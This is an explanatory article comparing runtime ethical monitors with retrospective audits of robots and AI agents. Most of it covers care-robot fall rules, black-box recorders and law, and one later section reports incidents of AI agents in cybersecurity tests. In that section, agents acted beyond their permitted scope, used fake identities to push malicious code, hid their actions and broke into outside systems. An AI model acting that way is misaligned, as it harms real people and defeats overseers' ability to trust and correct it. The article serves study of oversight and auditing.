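# Runtime Ethical Monitoring and Retrospective Auditing of Autonomous Systems

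## Two ways to check whether a system behaved ethically

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or software agent that chooses actions within a task without a person approving each one. For example, a care robot decides when to fetch a drink or call a nurse, and a driverless taxi decides when to brake. People expect such systems to follow norms, meaning legal, ethical or social standards of conduct. A lapse is any breach of a norm, whether the system does something forbidden or fails to do something required, even if no one is harmed.

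Once a system is in use, there are two broad ways to find its lapses. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the system's conduct against norms as the system acts. A retrospective audit examines records, outcomes and testimony afterward. The two methods use different information and differ in how much people can still change once they have the result.

### The fall rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot helps with cooking and watches for falls. Its fall rule is a SLEEC rule (named after the five adjectives in the paper's title), which is a machine-readable norm with stated exceptions. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four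 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call.

Under the first version of this rule, the robot would never have called for help when the user was unconscious and needed it most, because an unconscious person cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues therefore narrowed the exception so that the ban on calling applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. They also cut the ban from four minutes to one because the longer ban conflicted with a separate rule about smoke alarms. After that minute, the revised rule neither requires nor forbids a call. However, the paper later describes the robot's runtime safeguard as blocking the call unless the user assents, which treats silence as refusal and would again prevent a call for an unconscious user.

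Both halves of the rule address real problems. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, and 20 of those lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Lying on the floor for a long time was associated with serious injury, hospital admission and later moves into long-term care. Call alarms were widely available, but in most of the falls that led to a long wait, nobody used one. Some people saw the alarm as irrelevant to them, some worried about their independence, and others had practical trouble using it. A robot that always calls for help would override the people worried about their independence, while one that waits for a request would fail those who have trouble making one.

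The refusal also makes this an ethical check and not merely a technical one. Suppose the same robot must stay half a metre away from its user while it moves. Two engineers looking at the same range sensor reading will agree on whether it did. A refusal can't be measured this way, so someone has to decide whether "I'm fine, leave me" counts, whether the speaker is in a state to refuse, and how long the refusal holds. Calinescu and colleagues use spoken assent as a proxy for the user's autonomy, but the robot can comply with the user's recorded words and still fail to respect that autonomy. Fleming and Brayne found that severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long wait on the floor about eightfold after adjustment (with a wide confidence interval, 2 to 31), so the people most at risk include many whose "no" is hardest to interpret.

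Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe the contrast using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers the limits that law, regulation and safety impose. Soft ethics covers the choices left open within those limits, such as how to weigh a person's autonomy against a wider benefit, and several answers may be defensible. They argue that soft ethical requirements may lack crisp criteria for being satisfied. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, noted that standards were beginning to codify safety requirements for robots, but that it was less clear where ethical requirements should come from or what form they should take.

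Safety and ethics overlap. Keeping a safe distance also protects a person, and Autili and colleagues count safety as part of ethics. But one can check whether a robot kept a safe distance by measuring, whereas checking other ethical requirements involves interpreting a person's words and ranking one value against another.

### From the fall to the investigation

The timeline below follows the decision, using illustrative times. In this version, the user answers the robot and refuses help. The key evidence throughout is the trace, the time-ordered record of what the system sensed, decided and did.

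| Stage | Event | What a runtime monitor has | What a retrospective audit has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing (0:00) | The robot detects a person on the floor | The detection and its time | Nothing yet; the trace is growing |
| Choice (0:30) | The robot offers to call for help; the user says no | The reply as the speech software transcribed it, and the action the robot is about to take | Nothing yet |
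| Action (0:30 to 4:00) | The robot calls, or does not | The clock, and any call the robot has made so far | Nothing yet |
| Outcome (minutes to hours) | The user gets up, or a neighbour finds her | Whatever the sensors still pick up | Medical findings, the scene, the finished trace |
| Complaint (days) | A daughter asks why nobody called | Usually nothing new | A reason to look, and a place to start |
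| Investigation (weeks or more) | Investigators collect evidence | Its stored results, now part of the trace | The trace, interviews, the state of the equipment |

A monitor works while events are still happening, so its record is incomplete. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the theory of monitors, gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. If a user is unresponsive, the four-minute duty applies in full. A robot that has not called by minute three has neither met the duty nor broken it, so the correct verdict is inconclusive. If the robot calls at 3:10, the verdict becomes true. If 4:00 passes with no call, it becomes false. A forbidden call makes the verdict false immediately and permanently, as when a responsive user refuses help at 0:30 and the robot calls anyway at 0:50.

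An audit can draw on the whole trace and on evidence from outside it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators interview Rose, her neighbour, a paramedic and a cleaner. They also read the robot's ethical black box, a secure recorder modelled on the aircraft flight recorder, and find no entry for the fall. The cleaner's account helps explain the missing entry, because she had been wiping the robot down with disinfectant, which had almost certainly impaired its sensors. A runtime monitor that relied on those sensors would not have detected the fall, so it would not have reported the robot's failure to raise the alarm.

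Audits also depend on what the trace records. If the robot stored only "assent: no" and discarded the audio, an auditor may be unable to tell a refusal from a speech-recognition error. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) likewise notes that software that checks a log after a run has ended can reach a verdict only if the trace holds enough information.

Some writers use "audit" to mean more than an after-the-fact check. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, want auditing to include continuous monitoring of deployed systems, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also counts such monitoring as auditing. The definition in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) covers "present or past behaviour". The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing the two approaches, since the broader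 one includes both.

### Detecting, preventing and getting it wrong

A monitor that only reports lapses does not change the robot's behaviour. An enforcer is a runtime monitor that can also block, change or add actions. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes passive verification monitors from enforcement, which anticipates incorrect behaviour and counters it before it happens.

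A missing call is harder to prevent than a forbidden one. An enforcer can stop a forbidden call by blocking it after the robot chooses it but before the robot makes it. When a call is missing, there is no action to block, and the verdict "false" arrives only at four minutes, when the lapse is already complete. The enforcer therefore has to add the call earlier, say at 3:30, while the verdict is inconclusive and the robot might still call by itself.

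*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) has terms that fit this window. It divides a system's possible states into ethics-respectful, ethics-critical and ethics-disregarding. Corrective action can still bring the system back from an ethics-critical state, but not from an ethics-disregarding one. Under this scheme, a person on the floor at minute one puts the robot in an ethics-critical state, because a rule has been triggered and the robot can still fulfil it. Failing to carry out the obligation is one of the ways the paper lists that a system can enter an ethics-disregarding state.

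Any check, live or retrospective, can miss a lapse or raise a false alarm. The two error rates need to be measured separately, because a check can avoid all false alarms by reporting nothing or catch every lapse by reporting everything.

In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) used ceiling-mounted depth cameras to monitor seven residents of a Japanese care facility for Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Six of them fell. Two researchers reviewed all the video without knowing what the camera software or the staff had reported, and counted 74 falls in 6,272 hours.

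| Check | Falls found, of 74 | Share of reports that were real falls |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera software | 39 (52.7%) | 45.3% |
| Staff reports | 21 (28.4%) | 100% |

The software found nearly twice as many falls as the staff did, but about 47 of its 86 alerts were false. Those totals cover the whole study, including the period before the team updated the algorithm using recordings from the first four residents. On the remaining residents, whose recordings were not used in the update, the new version found 23 of 34 falls, but only 41.8% of its alerts were for real falls.

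This small study measured falls, not ethical lapses, but its errors would carry over into any monitor that used such a camera, because the fall rule begins with a fall. If the camera misses a fall, the four-minute clock never starts, the robot does not call, and the monitor misses the lapse. A false alert starts the clock when nobody has fallen, and if the robot then makes no call, the monitor reports a breach that never occurred. Spread over the study's 267 days of observation, the false alerts come to roughly one per resident every six days. That is a minor nuisance if the robot responds by asking "Are you okay?" but a serious one if it sends for an ambulance.

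Checking afterwards did not guarantee accuracy either. The staff relied on what they saw, loud noises and what residents told them, and missed 53 falls. The video review did far better because it was based on far more evidence, but the researchers still had to leave out a seventy-fifth fall, which happened outside the camera's view.

### Earlier and later checks

Both approaches examine what a deployed system actually does, whereas testing before deployment examines what it might do. One common method of such testing is model checking, in which software searches every possible run of a mathematical model of the system for one that breaks a requirement. Calinescu and colleagues show this with a candidate design that let a robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checking tool found a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes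 three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to get the user's assent and call for help, which exceeds the four-minute limit. The engineers could then correct the design before a real user fell.

Such a proof covers the model, which may leave out the disinfectant. Vadlamani and colleagues give the general reason for checking a system again in use. Tests beforehand cannot fully anticipate its conduct, because conditions shift, people change their behaviour in response to the system, and they use it for purposes its developers never planned for. Earlier analysis is still useful at runtime because, as Bollig points out, engineers typically use it to build the monitors they run on the live system.

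Checks on a deployed system vary in speed. An enforcer can act before the robot does. A passive monitor can flag the missing call a second after the deadline, too late to prevent the lapse but early enough to help the user, since a call at 4:01 still brings an ambulance. Software could apply the same rule to the day's log overnight and find the lapse eight hours later. Human investigation is slower still. Winfield and colleagues note that in fields such as aviation and healthcare, inquiries within a single organisation take days or weeks, and national ones months or years. By then the findings can only benefit later users. In Rose's case, the first recommendation is a backup communication link, so that a robot that loses Wi-Fi can still call for help.

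## How a retrospective audit reconstructs and judges conduct

Accident investigators in aviation, rail and healthcare try to establish what happened, why it happened, and how to stop it happening again. Winfield and colleagues built their framework for robot accidents on the same three questions. They stress that these investigators look for lessons and leave blame to others. Aviation rules bar anyone from using the evidence from major accident investigations to punish individuals, and organisations usually keep what staff tell their safety teams out of disciplinary proceedings, so that people will speak openly. Learning is harder to separate from blame in an ethical audit, because a finding that a robot breached a norm immediately raises the question of who is answerable for it.

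### Working back from the outcome

In the fictional case of Rose, whose robot did not call for help when she fell, the investigators first secure evidence before it changes. They photograph her flat, inspect the robot and extract 24 hours of data from its ethical black box. Delay is risky because recorders overwrite their oldest data. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's event recorder can hold as little as 30 seconds.

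The auditor must then align records from different devices to a common clock. Suppose a sensor in the home registers a fall at 14:00:00 and the robot logs its emergency call at 14:03:10, which appears to meet the fall rule's four-minute limit. If the robot's clock is a minute slow, the call went out at 14:04:10, ten seconds late.

Investigators can now assemble a sequence of events and use interviews to fill the gaps. Rose remembers slipping from a chair while reaching for a high cupboard, but nothing afterwards. Her neighbour was too shocked to notice much. The paramedic saw the robot wandering between rooms, and Rose's condition suggests that she was too weak to make herself heard from more than two metres away. She had also forgotten her fall-alarm bracelet that day. The black box shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub on and off for a day and had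 been asking aloud for help, which no witness mentioned. Winfield and colleagues advise investigators to corroborate testimony with physical evidence where possible, because witnesses can be unreliable.

The sequence must also include things that should have happened but did not, such as the missing alarm. Winfield and colleagues call these "unevents". An auditor needs a norm to identify them, because a robot fails to do countless things every minute and nearly all are irrelevant.

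The framework has no separate step for choosing which norm to apply. Rose's case hardly needs one, since raising the alarm was one of the robot's main functions, but other cases do. One example is the home robot whose first fall rule forbade a call unless the user agreed. If that robot left an unconscious user on the floor, an auditor applying the rule in force at the time would find that it had complied, while one applying the revised rule would find a lapse. Both findings are worth reporting because together they show that the fault lay in the rule, not in how the robot carried it out.

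The framework uses why-because analysis to find causes. Investigators put the accident at the top of a graph and link it to the events, states and unevents that led to it. They test each link with a counterfactual, asking whether the result would still have occurred without that factor. The graph for Rose's case has two accidents at the top, her fall and the missing alarm, and the team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall.

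The alarm failed for several reasons. The robot was too far away to hear Rose, disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and the broken connection to the hub cut it off from the sensors around the home. Even if the robot had heard her or detected the fall itself, it could not have sent an alarm without the hub. The bracelet also relied on the hub, so it would not have helped even if Rose had worn it.

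The counterfactual test is hard to apply to overlapping failures like these. Without the disinfectant, the alarm would still have failed, so on a strict reading the cleaning was not a cause. Investigators can avoid this problem by asking about each safeguard separately. The disinfectant helps explain why the robot did not detect the fall, while the broken connection explains why detecting it would not have been enough. The team's priorities fit this analysis. After the backup link, it recommends that the robot report connection faults to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. Its last recommendation is to stop using disinfectant on the robot.

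### What the ethical black box stores

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed the ethical black box in 2017. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard and invited comments. Under the draft, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

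One record in the box identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. Another gives the number of operating records and the dates they span. All the others are operating records, which can include:

- motor commands and the positions the motors actually reached;
- readings from touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors;
- sound clips and camera stills;
- the user's commands and the robot's replies;
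- battery level and Wi-Fi status;
- a code for each decision, with an optional reason.

The draft suggests logging movements and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images about every ten seconds, and commands and replies whenever they occur. At those rates, four minutes on the floor would produce about 120 sensor records and 24 images, but a one-second fall could happen between two readings.

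Each operating record includes both the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the two clocks disagree. In the draft's sample log, a user's "Run" command appears between records stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is stamped 08:40:27, the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is presumably a copying error. In a real log, an investigator would have to work out whether the order or the time was wrong to determine if the robot was under orders to stop during those 11 seconds.

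Records kept under the draft have some weaknesses as evidence. Every field in the operating records is optional, including sound and decisions, except for housekeeping such as times and checksums. The checksum, a short code calculated from a record's contents, can reveal accidental damage. But Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic one, so anyone who altered a record could calculate a matching code.

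The draft also has no dedicated field for the state of an onboard ethical reasoner, meaning software on the robot that applies norms or compares the consequences of its options. The closest match is the decision code with its optional reason, although manufacturers can add other fields. Recording more would help an auditor because a bare "no call" in the log could result from a misheard answer, an outdated rule or a real refusal that the robot correctly followed. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know what information the reasoner treated as true, which version of the rule and which exception it applied, which other options it evaluated, and whether another component overrode its choice.

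### The exoskeleton exercise

In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident to test both the recorder and the investigation process (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). They used a real exoskeleton, a powered device worn on the arms to help with lifting. Student volunteers played the wearer, his co-worker, a second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's expert. Only the volunteer playing the wearer knew the whole plot in advance. The two investigators arrived after the enactment, knowing only what type of robot was involved. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had experience of the subject and had co-written the original framework.

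In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike. They scuffle, Mike falls, and he accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting alone, until a box falls and hits him in the face.

The black box stored 12 values every second. Six covered the muscle sensors on Paul's upper arms and the signals that drove the elbow motors, and six covered the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. The muscle readings were missing because of a fault on the day.

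| Event | Witnesses | Log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scuffle | Both men confirmed the argument and physical contact, but Paul denied pushing | No arm movement by the exoskeleton; muscle readings missing | Could not tell whether Paul pushed Mike or Mike tripped |
| The falling box | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding; the manager thought Paul's emotional state had affected his control of it | All values dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power (high confidence) |

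The log mattered most for the second accident, where the manager's account pointed towards human error. The organisers had planned the power cut, so they knew the investigators had found the right answer. Real investigations rarely allow that check. The log gave Paul only weak support over the scuffle, because elbow readings could miss a shove that came from the shoulder or the whole body.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of power loss, but after the debriefing they recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is running, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder has failed. Their later caution is more convincing, especially as the recorder had already lost some of its data that day. Paul's statement that the exoskeleton stopped responding makes a real power failure the better explanation.

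The investigators also had to judge people's conduct. Paul broke a company rule by working without a supervisor, but his manager had only advised him to rest. The investigators recommended making instructions to rest mandatory and keeping co-workers at a minimum distance from the wearer. They also recommended a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load when it loses power, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. Most of these recommendations create new norms because existing ones did not cover the problem.

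The two investigators found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert and asked for software that could plot or replay it. With hindsight, they would have read it before the interviews to ask better questions. But they also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. This was a single one-day exercise with two investigators, so it cannot show how often the method gives the right answer.

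### Investigating a software agent

A software agent's trace is usually a transcript of its commands and their results, often with its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to investigate transcripts from its own tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

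In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. The team running the tests began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all the runs using automated transcript scans and expert analysis.

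Transcript review of this kind is a retrospective audit with a short delay. Reviewers judge actions the agent has already taken, but if they are quick enough they can prevent further ones. Here the delay was up to three days for the earliest actions. AISI acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the tests could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The choice of norm was less obvious than in Rose's case, because AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It judged them against the test's intended scope. GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, also confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

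Comparing runs helped explain why agents overstepped their permitted scope. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within that scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

In October, AISI published a second investigation, into the model's alignment. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test and put the model through them again, which investigators of a human accident cannot do.

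Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

Written reasoning therefore needs the same corroboration as human testimony. The answers to direct questions make it much harder to accept that the agent made an honest mistake about who was real, which an auditor might have concluded from the transcript alone. Replays also have a weakness, because the people in them really are simulated. A model that suspects this is correct, even if its reasons are bad, and might behave differently elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating undesired behaviour in such tests as important evidence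 of an alignment failure.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of being tested. Good behaviour in a test fits both explanations, so more transcripts of the same kind would not show which is correct.

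### Searching transcripts at scale

AISI had 122 runs to check, but companies have far more and use AI models to do much of the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed another set of transcripts that involved internet access, which Anthropic discovered only in August while gathering material for outside evaluators. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

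Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known cases again is reassuring, but four are too few to estimate how many the search would miss. The second pass also covered only what the first had flagged, and Claude was judging transcripts from other Claude models, which might share its blind spots. Human reviewers still have a role, and AISI's open-source tool, Transect, helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. The exoskeleton investigators had wanted a similar tool for their log.

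Transcripts also need protection from the agents. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that developers should treat tools that record agents' activity as critical to security.

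### Auditing a whole system

An incident investigation works backwards from a known outcome, while a periodic audit checks a sample of conduct against a norm, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose a company has a thousand care robots in use. An investigation of one missed call might find a damaged sensor. A yearly audit of all the calls could easily miss that sensor, but it might find that the robots respond more slowly to users with speech impairments, a pattern that no single case would reveal.

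Ethics-based auditing applies this approach to moral norms, using a structured process to assess whether a system's or organisation's conduct is consistent with chosen principles. In the care-robot example, an auditor concerned with fairness would first have to decide which differences in response times are unacceptable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The audits would cover safety and security practices across a whole company, including the AI systems it uses internally. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

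| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; partial access to system internals, records of past incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
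| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any process | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At the lowest level, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, so they could miss an agent's lapse if the company did not mention it. At AAL-2, they would see information on previous incidents but would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them.

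Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year.

They also point out that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software. An audit should therefore state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. To keep audits current, they would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, add reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automate the monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

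### What outside auditors can see

Investigating an AI agent's conduct often requires the cooperation of the company that built it. In July 2026, METR set out the questions that an outside investigation of a serious incident should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share the results. As The Decoder reported, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. AISI's replays show how much running the models can add, because investigators could not tell from the original transcripts how the model would answer a direct question about harm. Training data could help explain where the behaviour came from.

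Some of this access now exists. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wrote that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong, and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of such an arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not a lapse by an agent, but its terms would matter just as much in an ethical audit. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most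 informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is missing but cannot check it.

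## Why most ethical checks come after the event

Several writers believe that most oversight of autonomous systems works like an audit, finding lapses only after they have happened. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight of automated vehicles as often late and in response to incidents, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. An opinion article published by MIT Technology Review on 29 October 2026 makes a similar complaint about AI agents. It argues that companies rely mostly on luck and after-the-fact analysis to limit the damage, according to Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary.

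These writers all want more oversight, and none of them counts how many deployed systems have a live check on their conduct and how many face only later review. Such a count could settle the question, but none appears to exist. Some surveys cover related questions. In *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. A company that cannot measure output quality is unlikely to be checking subtler matters such as fairness, but the figure doesn't measure ethical checks directly.

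Incident totals are even less useful for judging how common live monitors are. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's count of documented AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and complains that safety too often becomes urgent only after something goes wrong. But when a live monitor prevents a lapse, there is usually no incident to document, so the total would look the same whether such monitors were rare or common. Legal duties at least show more clearly what companies have to do.

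### What the law requires, and when

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI in many medical devices. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. In the United States, the federal road safety regulator has a standing order on crashes involving automated vehicles, and three state laws cover large developers of frontier AI models.

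| Rule | Duties during operation | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Log events automatically (Article 12); enable a person to oversee, override or stop the system (Article 14) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life (Article 72); report serious incidents, normally within 15 days (Article 73) |
| UN Regulation 157 | Obey local traffic rules, keep a minimum distance, brake in an emergency | Keep records of when the system was on, asked the driver to take over or made an emergency manoeuvre |
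| US crash-reporting order | None | Report serious crashes within five days |
| California's SB 53 | No live check on each action | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | No live check on each action | From January 2027, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No live check on each action | From 2028, undergo a yearly independent audit |

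Logging happens during operation, but it only provides a record for someone to judge later. Article 14 allows live correction if the person overseeing the system notices the problem in time, but it does not require a runtime monitor that compares the system's conduct with norms. Regulation 157 comes closest to such a requirement, because the car itself must obey traffic rules as it drives.

Most of the reporting duties depend on harm, so they miss many lapses. Jian and colleagues mention a driverless Waymo taxi that reportedly made an illegal stop and hindered emergency crews. If no crash resulted, the US order would not normally require a report. California defines critical safety incidents as those involving death, injury, catastrophic risk or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases such risk, so an agent that misled a customer about a refund would not qualify. The AI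 Act is broader because it also treats breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, as serious incidents, even when nobody is physically hurt.

The EU duties have also been delayed. Most were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but Medsker and Virmani (2026) wrote later that month in *The accountability vacuum* that the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments, had pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. Under the original proposal, the logging and human-oversight duties would start by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter but concern the same high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the Act's high-risk classification applies.

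### Why institutions judge later

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a four-minute limit for calling an ambulance, from standards, such as reasonable care. A runtime monitor can check the time limit as events unfold. To decide whether an operator took reasonable care, a court has to ask what a sensible operator would have done with the information available, and much of that evidence emerges later. In Winfield and colleagues' fictional case, a woman named Rose has a robot that fails to raise the alarm after a cleaner wipes it with disinfectant. A court might want to know whether the manual warned against disinfectant and whether anyone had told the cleaner, neither of which the robot's sensors could detect.

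A negligence claim also cannot begin until someone has been harmed. Medsker and Virmani describe the usual method of finding fault as identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting a breach of that duty to an injury. They doubt that this method suits AI agents, whose actions arise from training data, design choices and live inputs that no single person or company fully controls. They also note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. The courts therefore may not hold anyone responsible for a lapse.

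These reasons explain why courts assign blame after the event, but they are weaker reasons for leaving out a live check. A monitor only has to detect whether the robot should be calling for help, not whether Rose's care provider is legally responsible, which is for the court to decide.

Some lapses are hard to recognise until their effects appear. A patient who follows bad advice from a health agent may not fall ill for months. A borrower may suspect discrimination only after hearing that a neighbour with similar finances got a loan. Regulators often learn of such cases through complaints, so they start with a harmed person and trace the cause. A live monitor could catch the bad advice if someone had written down what counts as bad, but it can't use the later illness as evidence.

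An outside auditor is also independent of the company operating the system. That company usually runs the monitor, chooses its alarm thresholds and loses money when the monitor interrupts a profitable task. It may also have caused the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to saying the agents "went rogue", because the phrase hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. An outside investigator could examine those conditions, including who set up the test and why, but a monitor that reads only the agents' commands would miss them.

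Independent checks do not have to come after the event, however. An outside body could approve a live monitor's rules, receive its alerts directly or test it without warning. Employee-like access could make these arrangements easier. Anthropic has started giving METR such access, and Singh notes that OpenAI has also promised it to outside evaluators.

An enforcer brings a further legal risk because it changes what the system does. Suppose a care robot correctly decides to call an ambulance, but its enforcer mishears the user's reply as a refusal and blocks the call. The enforcer's maker may now share responsibility for the user's injuries. A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there can likewise cause a crash behind it. A mistaken audit can also do damage, such as by ruining a company's reputation, but the company can usually dispute the finding before anyone acts on it. A cautious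 operator might therefore prefer a monitor that only records or sends alerts. That choice is also risky, because a court could decide that a reasonable operator would have installed an enforcer.

Cost also favors checking after the event. A live monitor has to run whenever the system does, whereas an auditor can examine a sample or wait for a complaint. If 1,000 robots each make 50 decisions a day that involve a norm, a monitor has to check 50,000 decisions daily, while an auditor might review 500. Mann (2026), in *Your AI agents are generating data you can’t afford to monitor*, warns that the growth in data from agents could overwhelm budgets and infrastructure. But an operator who discards data to save on storage may leave an auditor with nothing to examine, while a monitor can check data as they arrive and keep only the result. Live monitoring is also technically difficult because checks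 take computing time, norms are unclear, and sensors and safe fallbacks have limits.

### How much checking already happens live

Gaps in research may have contributed to the shortage of live ethical checks. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) surveys efforts to build human values into software. According to De Sanctis and colleagues, who built an enforcer for a care robot, the survey found that existing methods help during requirements and design, but that implementation and testing remain underexplored.

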